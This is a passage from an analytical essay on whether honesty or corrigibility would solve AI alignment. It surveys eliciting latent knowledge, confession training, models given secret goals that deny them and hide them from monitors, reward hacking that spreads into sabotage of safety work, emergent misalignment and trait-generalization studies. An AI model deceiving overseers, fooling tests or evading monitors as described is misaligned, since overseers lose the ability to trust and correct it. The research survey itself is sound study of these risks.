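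Some answers also need a machine to carry them out, because they involve too many decisions for people to make in time. An honest AI might describe the best plan accurately but, if put in charge, carry out a different one that suited its own goals, though it would admit this if asked. People could use another AI instead, but that AI might not follow the plan either. Honesty helps here, because people could ask the honest AI what the other one would do. An honest AI that understood other AIs well enough would nearly be a quick test for full value alignment.

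Finally, a true answer can leave out important facts. If the town asks only which site is cheapest for the dam, an honest AI can name the site without mentioning the village below it. The town could add, "Is there anything else we would want to know?" For this to work, the AI must again know what the residents value, and it must be willing to tell them what is relevant. An AI that prefers dams could truthfully give its reasons for building one and omit the reasons against, unless the definition of honesty also forbids misleading silence.

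### Getting an AI to report what it knows

The report by Christiano and colleagues is about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI to report things it knows but its trainers can't see. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and it chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. But a video can look good because someone has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

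The AI must have some grasp of such a trick, or it could not have predicted the video. So the developers add a part that answers questions, called the reporter, and train it on cases where people are sure what happened. They want the reporter to translate what the AI believes, but it might instead learn to work out what a person watching the video would say.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Reporter that translates the AI's beliefs | Reporter that imitates a person |
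|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A clumsy thief took it | Empty stand | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief took it and left a picture | Diamond | "Gone" | "Safe" |

Training can use only the cases in the first two rows, because people would label those in the last row wrongly. Both reporters get perfect scores on the first two rows, so the developers can't tell which reporter they have.

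Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training based only on feedback about an AI's behavior can't guarantee an honest AI, even if the feedback is always correct. Such training might still usually work, and the theorem doesn't rule out methods that examine an AI's internal workings.

Current models have a mild version of the problem. Africa and Pfau (2026) point out in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* that language models can often guess an author's gender from a piece of writing, but may reply that they have no personal information when the author asks. To allow more demanding tests, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained models to give poor answers on purpose when they think their overseer doesn't know the right one. Other researchers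 can now try to get the right answers out of these models.

### From small questions to a good future

Christiano and colleagues thought a solution to ELK might let developers construct a reward they would be happy for a powerful AI to maximize. They called ELK a good candidate for the part of alignment that contains most of the difficulty, which is close to calling it alignment-complete. But they also described it as much narrower than alignment, since work on it doesn't address the complexity of human values, the incentives of powerful optimizers or the meaning of corrigibility.

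They don't propose asking the AI what people should do. They say that even "How good are the consequences of action A?" is far outside the kind of question they hope to make an AI answer. They want it to answer only questions with clear answers that people already understand, such as whether the diamond is still there or whether a person on camera is really alive. Their route from there to a well-behaved AI runs roughly as follows:

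1. The AI considers several actions, such as locking the front door tonight or leaving it open, and predicts how each would affect its user by tomorrow.
2. The user asks simple questions about these possible future selves. One has eaten and slept, and another has missed a meal. The user picks the one they would most trust to make decisions.
3. The AI predicts whom that person would pick for the day after, and so on through a long chain.
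4. The AI takes the action that the last person in the chain would like best.

The people at the end of the chain have had time to think about questions that baffle us now, so the AI never has to know what is good. It doesn't need to predict their conclusions in detail either, because it can keep people safe and gather resources for them to use once they have decided. The most demanding condition of the simple reduction was that the AI already knows what people should do. Here the AI needs plain facts and predictions about people instead.

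The chain still depends on Christiano and colleagues' assumptions that an AI can keep people safe fairly easily while it pursues complicated plans, and that people are reasonable enough to pick good successors. The risk of a serious mistake also grows over time. If each day carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error that made the process fail, it would have only about a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000 days, or about 27 years. They answer that people already run this risk, because everyone's choices today shape who they will be tomorrow. That is a fair defense of the plan, but full value alignment is supposed to do better than leaving people to make their usual mistakes.

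Manipulation is harder to deal with. Suppose someone designs an advertisement so clever that a person who sees it decides, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing in between looks wrong to them, so simple questions won't reveal the manipulation. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing this person with versions of them who happened to see other advertisements. If almost none of those versions care about paperclips, the AI should discount the one who does. But the AI would then have to answer questions about things that never happened, and they aren't sure that a solution to ELK would cover those.

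The proposal also produces only a reward, which may not be enough to align an AI. Christiano and colleagues accept that an AI trained on a perfect reward might behave well during training and catastrophically afterwards, though they hope the techniques that solve ELK would help with this too. The proposal therefore lacks the last step needed to reduce alignment to ELK, and they present the other steps as a rough sketch.

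Nate Soares of MIRI doubted that honesty would last long enough to be useful, in a comment in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022). Soares expects an AI to become much more capable quite suddenly, and the reporter might then be unable to interpret its new concepts. To keep up, the reporter would have to become more capable just as suddenly, and people would need a way to keep it honest during that change. Like Gillen's objection to corrigibility, this implies that a true solution would be harder to find, but it doesn't refute the reduction.

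In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use honesty to prevent particular harms, which is a less ambitious goal than full value alignment. They would train an AI only to estimate how likely statements are to be true, and never reward it for the effects of its answers. A separate program would use it to estimate the chance that an answer or action will cause those harms, and would withhold anything too risky. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous because of hidden goals. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse of the predictions. Someone also has to specify the harms. A short list might be enough to prevent disasters, but full value alignment would need a list of everything people value.

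### Models that confess and carry on

The reduction treats honesty as something people can use to get good behavior. In recent experiments, researchers trained models directly for honesty and recorded the effect on the models' behavior.

In 2025 OpenAI researchers introduced a method called confessions. After a model answers a request, the researchers prompt it to report what a good answer should have done, whether its answer did it, and any doubts. Another AI judges the report and rewards it only for honesty. Nothing the model admits affects its reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated can confess and keep that reward.

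In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect a model to get more reward for confessing honestly than for lying. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 percent chance of fooling the tests. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. If the model denies cheating in its confession, it might also fool the judge half the time. But a model that admits cheating can show exactly how it did so, and if the judge confirms such admissions more than half the time, admitting it has the higher expected reward.

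One experiment tested the idea with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge missed more and more of these failures. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent as the model learned to admit its cheating.

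In a later comparison on other tests, training made the model more likely to report bad behavior as a failure, whereas before it had often said it was unsure. It did worse on one test that gave it a reason to underperform on purpose, where it usually admitted to wrong answers without saying why it had given them. Barak and colleagues say that confessions report misalignment but don't prevent it.

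The blogger abhishuoza got a similar result with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the same kind of task. The model's confessions became more honest over 100 training steps. The share of answers with the right word counts rose from 5 to 10 percent, but that is only about three more answers out of 64 and could easily be chance. The model still put false counts after its sentences in 81 percent of answers, down from 95. Many of the false confessions seemed to come from not checking. When the blogger told untrained models to number every word before confessing, most of the errors disappeared. Some of the apparent gain in honesty may therefore come from more careful checking.

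In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested models that had a stronger reason to lie. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ordinary tasks along with a secret goal, such as sharing the user's location with an outside address, and told it to keep the goal confidential. When they asked about the goal afterwards, the model always denied having one. Next, they trained it on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was right.

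After this training, the model admitted to its secret goals almost every time. The score for detecting these goals by questioning the model rose from 0 to 0.98, where 1 means no missed cases or false alarms. But the model carried out the goals about as often as before and was just as good at hiding them from a monitor while it worked. The training also reduced how often it followed its developers' instructions when a user contradicted them, from 72 to 61 percent, so it may have admitted its goals partly because it was less likely to obey the order to keep quiet.

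Li and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the model learning to report its beliefs rather than the facts. On hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, training it to call its answers false mostly removed the effect, while training it to call them true, as it believed, restored much of it. This fits the distinction between honesty and knowledge that the first condition of the reduction depends on.

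Honesty varies unpredictably when developers don't train for it. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle and rewarded only correct solutions. The final models solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 percent. Ten models trained onward from the same halfway point, with different random choices, admitted between 11 and 88 percent of their failures. The researchers narrowed the range by penalizing the model for drifting from its original behavior on failed attempts, though this somewhat reduced the small models' skill. A method for honesty has to work reliably to count as a solution, and testing skill alone would not show whether it did.

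The models in these experiments are far less capable than the superintelligent systems in the argument, and a model that confesses to a miscounted sentence may not confess to a plan for taking power. Still, the experiments show that a model's honest reporting can improve a great deal while its conduct hardly changes, so people would have to improve its conduct themselves. Confession training works because the model is not penalized for what it admits, so the obvious method, punishing admitted misconduct, would give it a reason to hide things again. Developers could instead use the confessions to find and repair faulty tests and judges. That is useful and perhaps inexpensive, but it improves conduct only as far as the developers know what conduct they want.

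Honesty is therefore alignment-hard only under strong assumptions. Solving it would probably solve alignment if the AI already knows what people value and tells them everything they would want to know, and if people have a safe way to act on the answers. Most of the benefit would then come from the AI's knowledge. Honesty would let people use that knowledge safely, which is a large part of the problem but not all of it.

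### Whether an aligned AI would ever lie

The membership half depends on whether a method for full value alignment would produce honest AIs. People value things besides the truth. Someone might be glad, on reflection, that an AI lied to them about a surprise party, or falsely told a dying parent that the family had stopped quarreling. An AI that weighed these things as people do would presumably lie sometimes.

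An AI has a strong reason to tell kind lies only rarely. Suppose 1,000 patients ask an AI about their test results, and 50 of them are seriously ill. The AI judges that ten of the 50 would be happier not knowing and tells them they are fine. Of the 960 patients it has told are fine, one in 96 is ill. The 950 healthy patients therefore can't be as certain of their results as an honest AI could have made them, even if they ask again. Refusing to answer the ten would reveal that they are ill, unless the AI also refused some healthy patients. An AI that talks to millions of people would have to weigh this loss of trust whenever it considered a kind lie.

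People may value being able to trust an AI so much that a fully aligned AI would never deceive them. Its honesty would then follow from what people value, not from the definition of full value alignment. A patient who has asked in advance for comforting lies is a hard case for the view that full value alignment includes honesty by definition.

Honesty could also pass the membership test without the aligned AI being honest itself, because people could ask it to build them a separate AI that is. It would have little reason to refuse, since people could keep the honest AI for questions where they want the plain truth. But they would have to take the aligned AI's word that the new one was honest. If it would lie to them for their own good about an illness, it might also lie about this.

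## Worst-case hardness, typical cases and approximate solutions

An AI that hardly ever lied, or one that nearly always accepted correction, would fall short of what the reductions to honesty and corrigibility assume, but it might still be good enough for most purposes. The theory of NP-completeness can't settle whether it would be, because it concerns exact answers to every instance of a problem. Even when a problem is NP-complete, the instances people meet may be easy, and a fast method may get close to the right answer.

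### Hard problems with easy instances

Engineers check chip designs by translating them into logical formulas, which they test with programs called SAT solvers. These programs can handle formulas with more than a million variables, even though the number of possible assignments to a million variables has about 300,000 digits. The solvers succeed because chip designs are highly structured, so setting one variable may force the values of thousands of others.

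Random formulas lack this structure. They are hardest at about 4.3 clauses per variable, where roughly half of them are satisfiable. At that ratio, a solver that can handle a formula with a million variables from a chip can fail on a random formula with fewer than a thousand.

The traveling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is also NP-hard. Twenty cities already allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ trips. Yet in 2006 a team that included the mathematician William Cook found a route through 85,900 points that a laser had to visit on a computer chip, and proved it was the shortest. The proof took about 136 years of computing time, spread over many machines.

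Aaronson argues that the common objection that complexity theory studies only the worst case has become much less true since the 1980s, largely because of cryptography. A code is useless if only a few rare messages are hard to break, so cryptographers need problems that are hard on average. Calculating discrete logarithms, the basis of several codes, is as hard on random inputs as on the worst ones. When Aaronson wrote, nobody knew whether any NP-complete problem had this property.

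He also points out that the instances that normally arise in practice are hard to define. A claim about typical cases needs a probability distribution over instances, like the one in von Ahn and colleagues' definition of an AI problem.

### Answers that are nearly right

Some NP-hard problems become easy if people accept a slightly worse answer. In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to pack the most valuable set within a weight limit. One method rounds the values to coarser units and finds the best set for the rounded values. For n items, this takes about n³/ε steps, ignoring constant factors, to get within a fraction ε of the best value. With 100 items, that is 100 million steps to get within 1 percent and a billion to get within 0.1 percent. Trying every set would mean checking about 10³⁰ of them.

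Other problems are hard even to approximate. If every clause of a 3-SAT formula has three different variables, a random assignment satisfies 87.5 percent of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on this is NP-hard, even for satisfiable formulas. If a polynomial-time method always satisfied 99 percent of the clauses in such formulas, P would equal NP.

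Maximum clique is even harder to approximate. A clique is a group of vertices that are all joined to each other. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell n-vertex graphs with a clique of n⁰·⁹ vertices from those with no clique larger than n⁰·¹. For a million vertices, those sizes are about 250,000 and 4. These figures only illustrate the gap, because the theorem concerns graphs that grow without limit.

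A reduction that works for exact answers can turn a good approximation into a bad one. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. The vertices outside a cover always form an independent set, so the vertices outside the smallest cover form the largest independent set. An easy way to find a cover at most twice as large as the smallest is to add both ends of any edge that has neither end in the cover, and repeat until no such edge remains.

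Suppose a graph has 1,000 vertices and its largest independent set has ten, so its smallest vertex cover has 990. A cover containing all 1,000 vertices is only about 1 percent larger than the smallest, but it leaves no vertices for the independent set. A reduction from full value alignment to honesty could have the same problem. It might turn perfect honesty into full value alignment but 99 percent honesty into nothing useful.

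### What an instance of alignment would be

For 3-SAT, an instance is a formula. Writers who call alignment hard have at least three kinds of instance in mind:

| Instance | What a worst-case solution must do | Who or what chooses the instances |
|---|---|---|
| A situation | Make one AI behave well in every situation | Users, attackers, chance and the AI's own plans |
| An AI system | Align or check any AI that anyone could build | Mostly the developers |
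| A set of values | Align an AI with any values, however strange | Evolution, culture and personal history |

Nayebi's lower bounds, for example, hold for worst-case objectives and starting beliefs, so they belong partly in the last row. But people want to align AI with only one set of values, or a few, and a single instance can't be hard in the complexity-theoretic sense. For any given formula, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer instantly, though someone still has to find out which.

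The same issue came up in *The Unique Games Conjecture and FAI*, an online forum discussion. According to the conjecture, no efficient method can distinguish, for some coloring problems, networks where 99 percent of the constraints can hold together from networks where at most 1 percent can. The original poster worried that satisfying human values was a problem of this kind. One commenter saw no reason to think so, and added that even if it were, nobody had chosen human values to be as difficult as possible.

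### What a 99 percent solution would be worth

An assistant that handles 99 percent of email correctly would be very useful if it asked about the other 1 percent, but not if it sent the company's passwords to strangers in those cases, because the harm would outweigh the benefit of the email it handled correctly.

The percentage could also refer to how much of human values an AI shares. Yudkowsky has argued that even a small omission could deprive people of most of what they want. In his example, an AI that has nearly every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with a single excellent experience, repeated forever.

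Alternatively, a 99 percent solution might be a starting point. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argues that an AI close enough to alignment will become fully aligned, because it will have good intentions and enough information to work out its mistakes or be persuaded of them. If so, a 99 percent solution would be worth nearly as much as a complete one. Christiano made a similar claim about corrigibility. Gillen's objection that hidden flaws may surface only after an AI becomes more capable applies here too.

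### How a search finds the exceptions

A powerful AI could turn rare failures into common ones. Suppose one plan in 10,000 would be a disaster but looks better to human judges than any good plan. Someone who compares ten plans has about a 0.1 percent chance of coming across one. An AI that compares 100,000 plans and proposes the one the judges would like best has a more than 99.99 percent chance of proposing a disaster, even though the judges are just as accurate in both cases.

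This depends on the judges mistakenly giving disastrous plans especially high scores, since a longer search wouldn't pick them if they had only average scores. But choosing the highest score out of many tends to favor plans the judges have overrated, so some effect of this kind is reasonable to expect.

In an August 2026 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, AI alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving said that a program trained to beat a Go player of fixed, modest strength soon becomes bad at Go. It learns tricks that work on that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. Irving thinks the same will happen when people train AIs on rewards weaker than the AIs themselves.

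In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes an approach to research that focuses on the worst case. He proposes a method of training AI, tries to think of a plausible story in which it produces an "egregiously misaligned" AI, and then changes the method to rule the story out. He uses the term for an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. In one such story, which resembles the diamond vault, an AI fools the cameras people watch. He doesn't know whether this would happen, but the possibility is enough reason for him to change the method.

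This differs from the worst case in complexity theory, where a theorist can specify every vertex and edge of the graph that defeats an algorithm. Nobody can describe a possible future in such detail, so Christiano checks whether a story still seems possible as he makes it more concrete. In one story, an AI predicted everything by simulating atoms, and its predictions gave people no way to find out what was happening out of view. This was impossible, because a computer can't run such a detailed simulation of a world that includes itself. However, people still couldn't find out what was happening out of view in a version with a cruder simulation, so he kept that version.

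One advantage of the method is that imagining a failure is often quicker than finding out how a real system behaves. Christiano put the chance of finding an approach with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent, and hoped that a failed search would at least show which cases are hard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded, acknowledges that the method may miss approaches that exploit the structure of realistic AI models. Similarly, requiring an algorithm to be fast on every formula would rule out SAT solvers, which are fast on many practical formulas but not all.

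### What builders can choose

Developers don't have to build the worst possible AI, but this freedom helps only if they can recognize a good design. A commenter on Christiano's essay observed that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet nearly all real bridges stay up. Another commenter replied that this is because engineers can design a bridge that stands, and that nobody yet knows how to do the equivalent for AI.

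A common argument from Rice's theorem leaves out this freedom. The theorem, from 1953, is about properties of what programs compute, such as never printing the letter X. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. Alignment is presumably a property of this kind, so no algorithm can check every possible AI for it. People sometimes conclude that nobody could ever build an AI and prove that it is aligned.

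That conclusion doesn't follow. As a commenter on *The Unique Games Conjecture and FAI* pointed out, the lack of a general test doesn't rule out a proof about a particular AI. Similarly, no general test can determine whether any given program halts, but a program that prints "hello" and stops provably halts.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts the theorem but rejects the pessimistic conclusion. Their proof uses an AI that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. No checker can be right about this AI, but developers have no reason to build it. They can start with simple components that provably have the desired property and combine them in ways that preserve it.

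One of their designs has three parts:

1. A model that always finishes within a fixed number of steps produces an answer.
2. A judge, which is a program that encodes what people consider acceptable, approves or rejects the answer.
3. If the judge rejects it, the system gives a fixed answer that the judge is known to accept.

Every answer from this system is acceptable to the judge, whatever happens inside the model. This approach is much more practical than checking the model on every input, because there are about 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs of 100 eight-bit characters.

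The guarantee depends on the quality of the judge. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty, and for full value alignment the judge would have to contain most of the solution. They also warn that the guarantee can fail if the model runs in a loop, as AI agents do, because a judge that approves each step separately may miss the steps' combined effect. They suggest forcing the agent to stop after a limited number of steps.

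In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that a proof about today's system may not apply after the system rewrites itself. He proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the next change, and concludes that only systems whose behavior has stopped changing can have lasting guarantees.

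The theorem again covers every possible system, but builders can avoid the worst ones. If an AI can rewrite everything except its judge and time limit, its behavior can keep changing while every answer still passes the judge. Gumbau Mezquita considers such safeguards a sacrifice of generality. They may be, but being unable to remove the judge is a small loss if the judge is good. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also doubts the first step, arguing that Rice's theorem can't always settle whether traits such as being moral are undecidable.

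None of this shows that anyone can build a provably aligned AI. It removes one reason for thinking that nobody can.

### Adversaria and Basinland

In October 2025 Irving, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a talk that Edmund Lau and others wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. It describes two worlds we might be in.

In Adversaria, alignment is a security problem. Training produces capable AIs that find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they wanted. A safety method must therefore work in the worst case, and a partial solution can be dangerous because it gives people false confidence. Researchers would need more time, a much deeper understanding of intelligence and tight restrictions on how people use AI.

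In Basinland, alignment is hard, but nothing is working against the developers. Training can settle into many stable patterns of behavior, or basins. If a model is close to a good basin, automated methods and other AIs can move it there. Developers can make some mistakes, and several partial solutions can add up to a complete one. They would still need to monitor their models, since Basinland is "not safe, only non-adversarial".

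Irving took the idea from the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five possible worlds that differ in how hard NP problems are. In one, called Heuristica, NP-complete problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. Mathematics alone determines which of Impagliazzo's worlds is real, but the way developers train and use AI may determine which of Irving's two extremes is closer to the truth.

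In Basinland, a 99 percent solution could be enough to get a model into a good basin, whereas in Adversaria, AIs would look for the 1 percent it doesn't cover. Irving told 80,000 Hours that developers won't be able to specify a superintelligence's goals precisely in time, so the only hope is that precise goals aren't necessary.

### Telling the two worlds apart

The write-up says nobody knows which world we are in. It proposes questions that could help settle this, such as which kinds of training produce robust alignment and whether any method of oversight keeps working beyond human-level intelligence, but says they may not yet be precise enough for any single answer to be decisive.

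A more direct test would be to give copies of a model a few bad habits and continue their ordinary training. If the copies lost the habits, that would suggest a basin. If they became better at hiding the habits or at exploiting their overseers, that would suggest Adversaria. Irving has proposed a similar but larger experiment, in which researchers would save around a thousand versions of a small model as its training took different paths, and map where the paths split and rejoined. The map might show when developers most need to intervene.

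Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving cofounded in 2026, aims to find principled reasons to expect that an AI that behaves well in situations people control will also behave well in situations they can't control. One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method makes unsafe behavior acceptably rare given enough data and time. Such guarantees exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution hopes to prove some for neural networks by making assumptions about how training works.

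The evidence so far is mixed. On the discouraging side, Irving points out that developers have tried hard to stop reward hacking, but the models they release still do it. Good behavior also doesn't always carry over to new tasks. Around 2022 Irving worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model trained to answer factual questions without being racist. After the team also trained it on poetry, it still answered questions properly but readily wrote racist poems.

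Oversight also has a known weakness. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which pairs of people debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answer. Even though both debaters were human, some dishonest ones won with long, plausible arguments containing a mistake that neither side could find. Their opponents could say that something seemed wrong, but not what. Irving says there is still no good solution, and expects that other methods of using AIs to supervise stronger AIs could have the same problem.

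The most hopeful evidence comes from fine-tuning experiments in which training a model to behave well in one respect also improved its behavior in others. This is roughly what one would expect in Basinland, but Irving gives it limited weight because none of the models were superintelligent. Reward hacking has persisted, which seems to be evidence against an easy version of Basinland, in which ordinary corrections are enough to make a nearly aligned model fully aligned. A harder version, in which good basins exist but current training doesn't reach them, is still possible.

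## Whether good and bad traits move together in trained models

If solving one part of alignment solved the rest, training a model to behave better in one respect should improve its behavior in others. Since 2025, researchers have run many relevant experiments in which they train a model on something narrow, such as computer code or medical advice, and then test how it behaves elsewhere. They didn't design these experiments to test alignment-completeness, so the conclusions about it here are not theirs.

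The experiments show how often traits change together and whether training can separate them. They can't establish a reduction, because a reduction has to work for any solution to a problem and each experiment covers only a few training methods and models.

### How one bad habit spreads

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security holes nobody had asked for. Afterwards the model gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

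*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The second control is more informative because the code was still insecure and only the apparent reason for writing it had changed. Learning to write insecure code evidently doesn't cause the effect by itself, but learning to secretly harm the person who asked for help seems to.

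Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect from bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They asked the models 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers made the model misaligned, and none of the sets of correct answers did. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank.

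To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the activity of the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62 percent by strengthening a single feature.

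Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that training it on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate a villain, including the villain's other behavior. Researchers still disagree about this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists two rival explanations, one based on the intentions implied by the training data and the other on the training process itself.

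Training the insecure-code model on only about 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 percent, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

### Whether the bad traits have to spread together

Models can misbehave in different ways, even though a single toxic persona might suggest that misconduct is all one thing. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Strengthening the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate.

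Most models also do not show the effect consistently. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open-source models it tested became misaligned consistently across repeated training runs. The misalignment appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training sooner.

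*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can deliberately separate bad traits. A model can learn a narrow misbehavior without becoming generally misaligned if training adds a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The bad traits tend to arrive together in ordinary training because general misalignment fits the data better and is a more stable solution. A reduction couldn't rely on this link, because a developer who trains the model differently can get one trait without the others.

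### Reward hacking

The examples of insecure code and bad advice were artificial, but reward hacking arises in ordinary training. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave models documents describing ways to cheat on training tasks, then trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks where those tricks worked. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways and even tried to sabotage safety work, as Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) recount in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*.

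MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the spread with a variant of inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly asks for the bad behavior. As with the insecure code written for teaching, the request changes what the behavior implies about the model, so a model that cheats when told to gets less evidence that it is a cheat.

In an OpenAI experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, and the effects spread less widely. The model gave no misaligned answers to their 44 questions, but it became more deceptive, made up more facts and sabotaged oversight more often. A developer who looked only at those questions would have thought the cheating was an isolated fault.

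### Whether good habits spread too

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tried the opposite experiment. They replaced 5 percent of a model's reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations in fields such as health, law and business, where the reward depended on fifteen good traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility. A second model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

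The first model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. The control was a third model, trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness. It showed no significant improvement, so the first model's gains came from its reward rather than from the conversations.

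In a stricter experiment, all the added conversations were about health. That model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400 out of 1.

Some of the improvement may come from refusing more often. The model trained on all the fields refused 23.9 percent of requests on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2 percent for the ordinary model. However, on the questions that both models answered, the model trained on all the fields still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

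This is the best evidence that good behavior spreads, and it resembles emergent misalignment in reverse. But the health experiment narrowed the subject of the conversations and still rewarded good behavior in general. Alignment-completeness is about whether one trait, such as honesty, brings the others with it. That isn't settled by a model that learns to be honest, careful and fair to patients and then treats programmers the same way.

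Two smaller studies have the same limitation. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) started from a model trained only to be helpful. Training it on examples that followed a written set of principles made it safer even on kinds of harm the examples left out. In *some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, a class project at Harvard, training a model on good answers about bioethics improved its answers about environmental policy.

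If one underlying quality drove all good behavior, a model that did well on one alignment test would usually do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many such tests. The average correlation between two tests was 0.107, slightly more than chance would produce.

### Changing one trait at a time

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, come closer to testing the claim. They raised 24 traits, including honesty, cooperation and power-seeking, one at a time in three models and measured what happened to the rest. They used four methods, from a simple instruction to reinforcement learning. On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as much as the trait they targeted.

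Training one trait sometimes made others worse. Training on examples of cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, by an average of 0.84 standard deviations on the researchers' scale. Training a model to say it was sentient raised its drive for self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations.

The effects between traits were also not always mutual. When the researchers trained models on examples, the effect of trait A on trait B correlated only weakly with the effect of B on A (0.18). The correlation was higher under reinforcement learning (0.56). The traits also fell into three groups instead of one. Honesty was grouped with cooperation and rule-based ethics, while caring about the user was grouped with agreeableness, so training for honesty would give little reason to expect care for the user to follow.

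Some of the movement was unrelated to the trait being trained. Hunter and colleagues also trained models on examples that targeted no particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this shifted traits about half as much as training on a different trait usually did. Across the training runs, that model tended to drift back towards its state before it was trained as an assistant. Experiments without this control may mistake the drift for a link between traits. The individual figures are uncertain because the researchers ran each combination only once and their examples of one trait inevitably contained hints of others.

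*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a more direct test of honesty. Researchers made the model Llama-3.3-70B misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, which also made it less honest on the MASK benchmark. They then adjusted its internal activity to make it more honest, using two methods:

| State of the model | Honesty score | Misaligned answers |
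|---|---|---|
| Before the financial training | 56.3% | 0% |
| After it | 46.2% | 40.7% |
| First method of adding honesty | 79.4% | 24.2% |
| Second method | 74.6% | 20.8% |

Both methods made the model much more honest than it was at the start, but they removed only 40 to 50 percent of its misalignment. The method that produced the larger gain in honesty removed less of the misalignment. So greater honesty improved the model's other behavior without fully restoring it, which fits the experiments in which models learned to confess to misconduct but continued it.

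### Repairing ten failures

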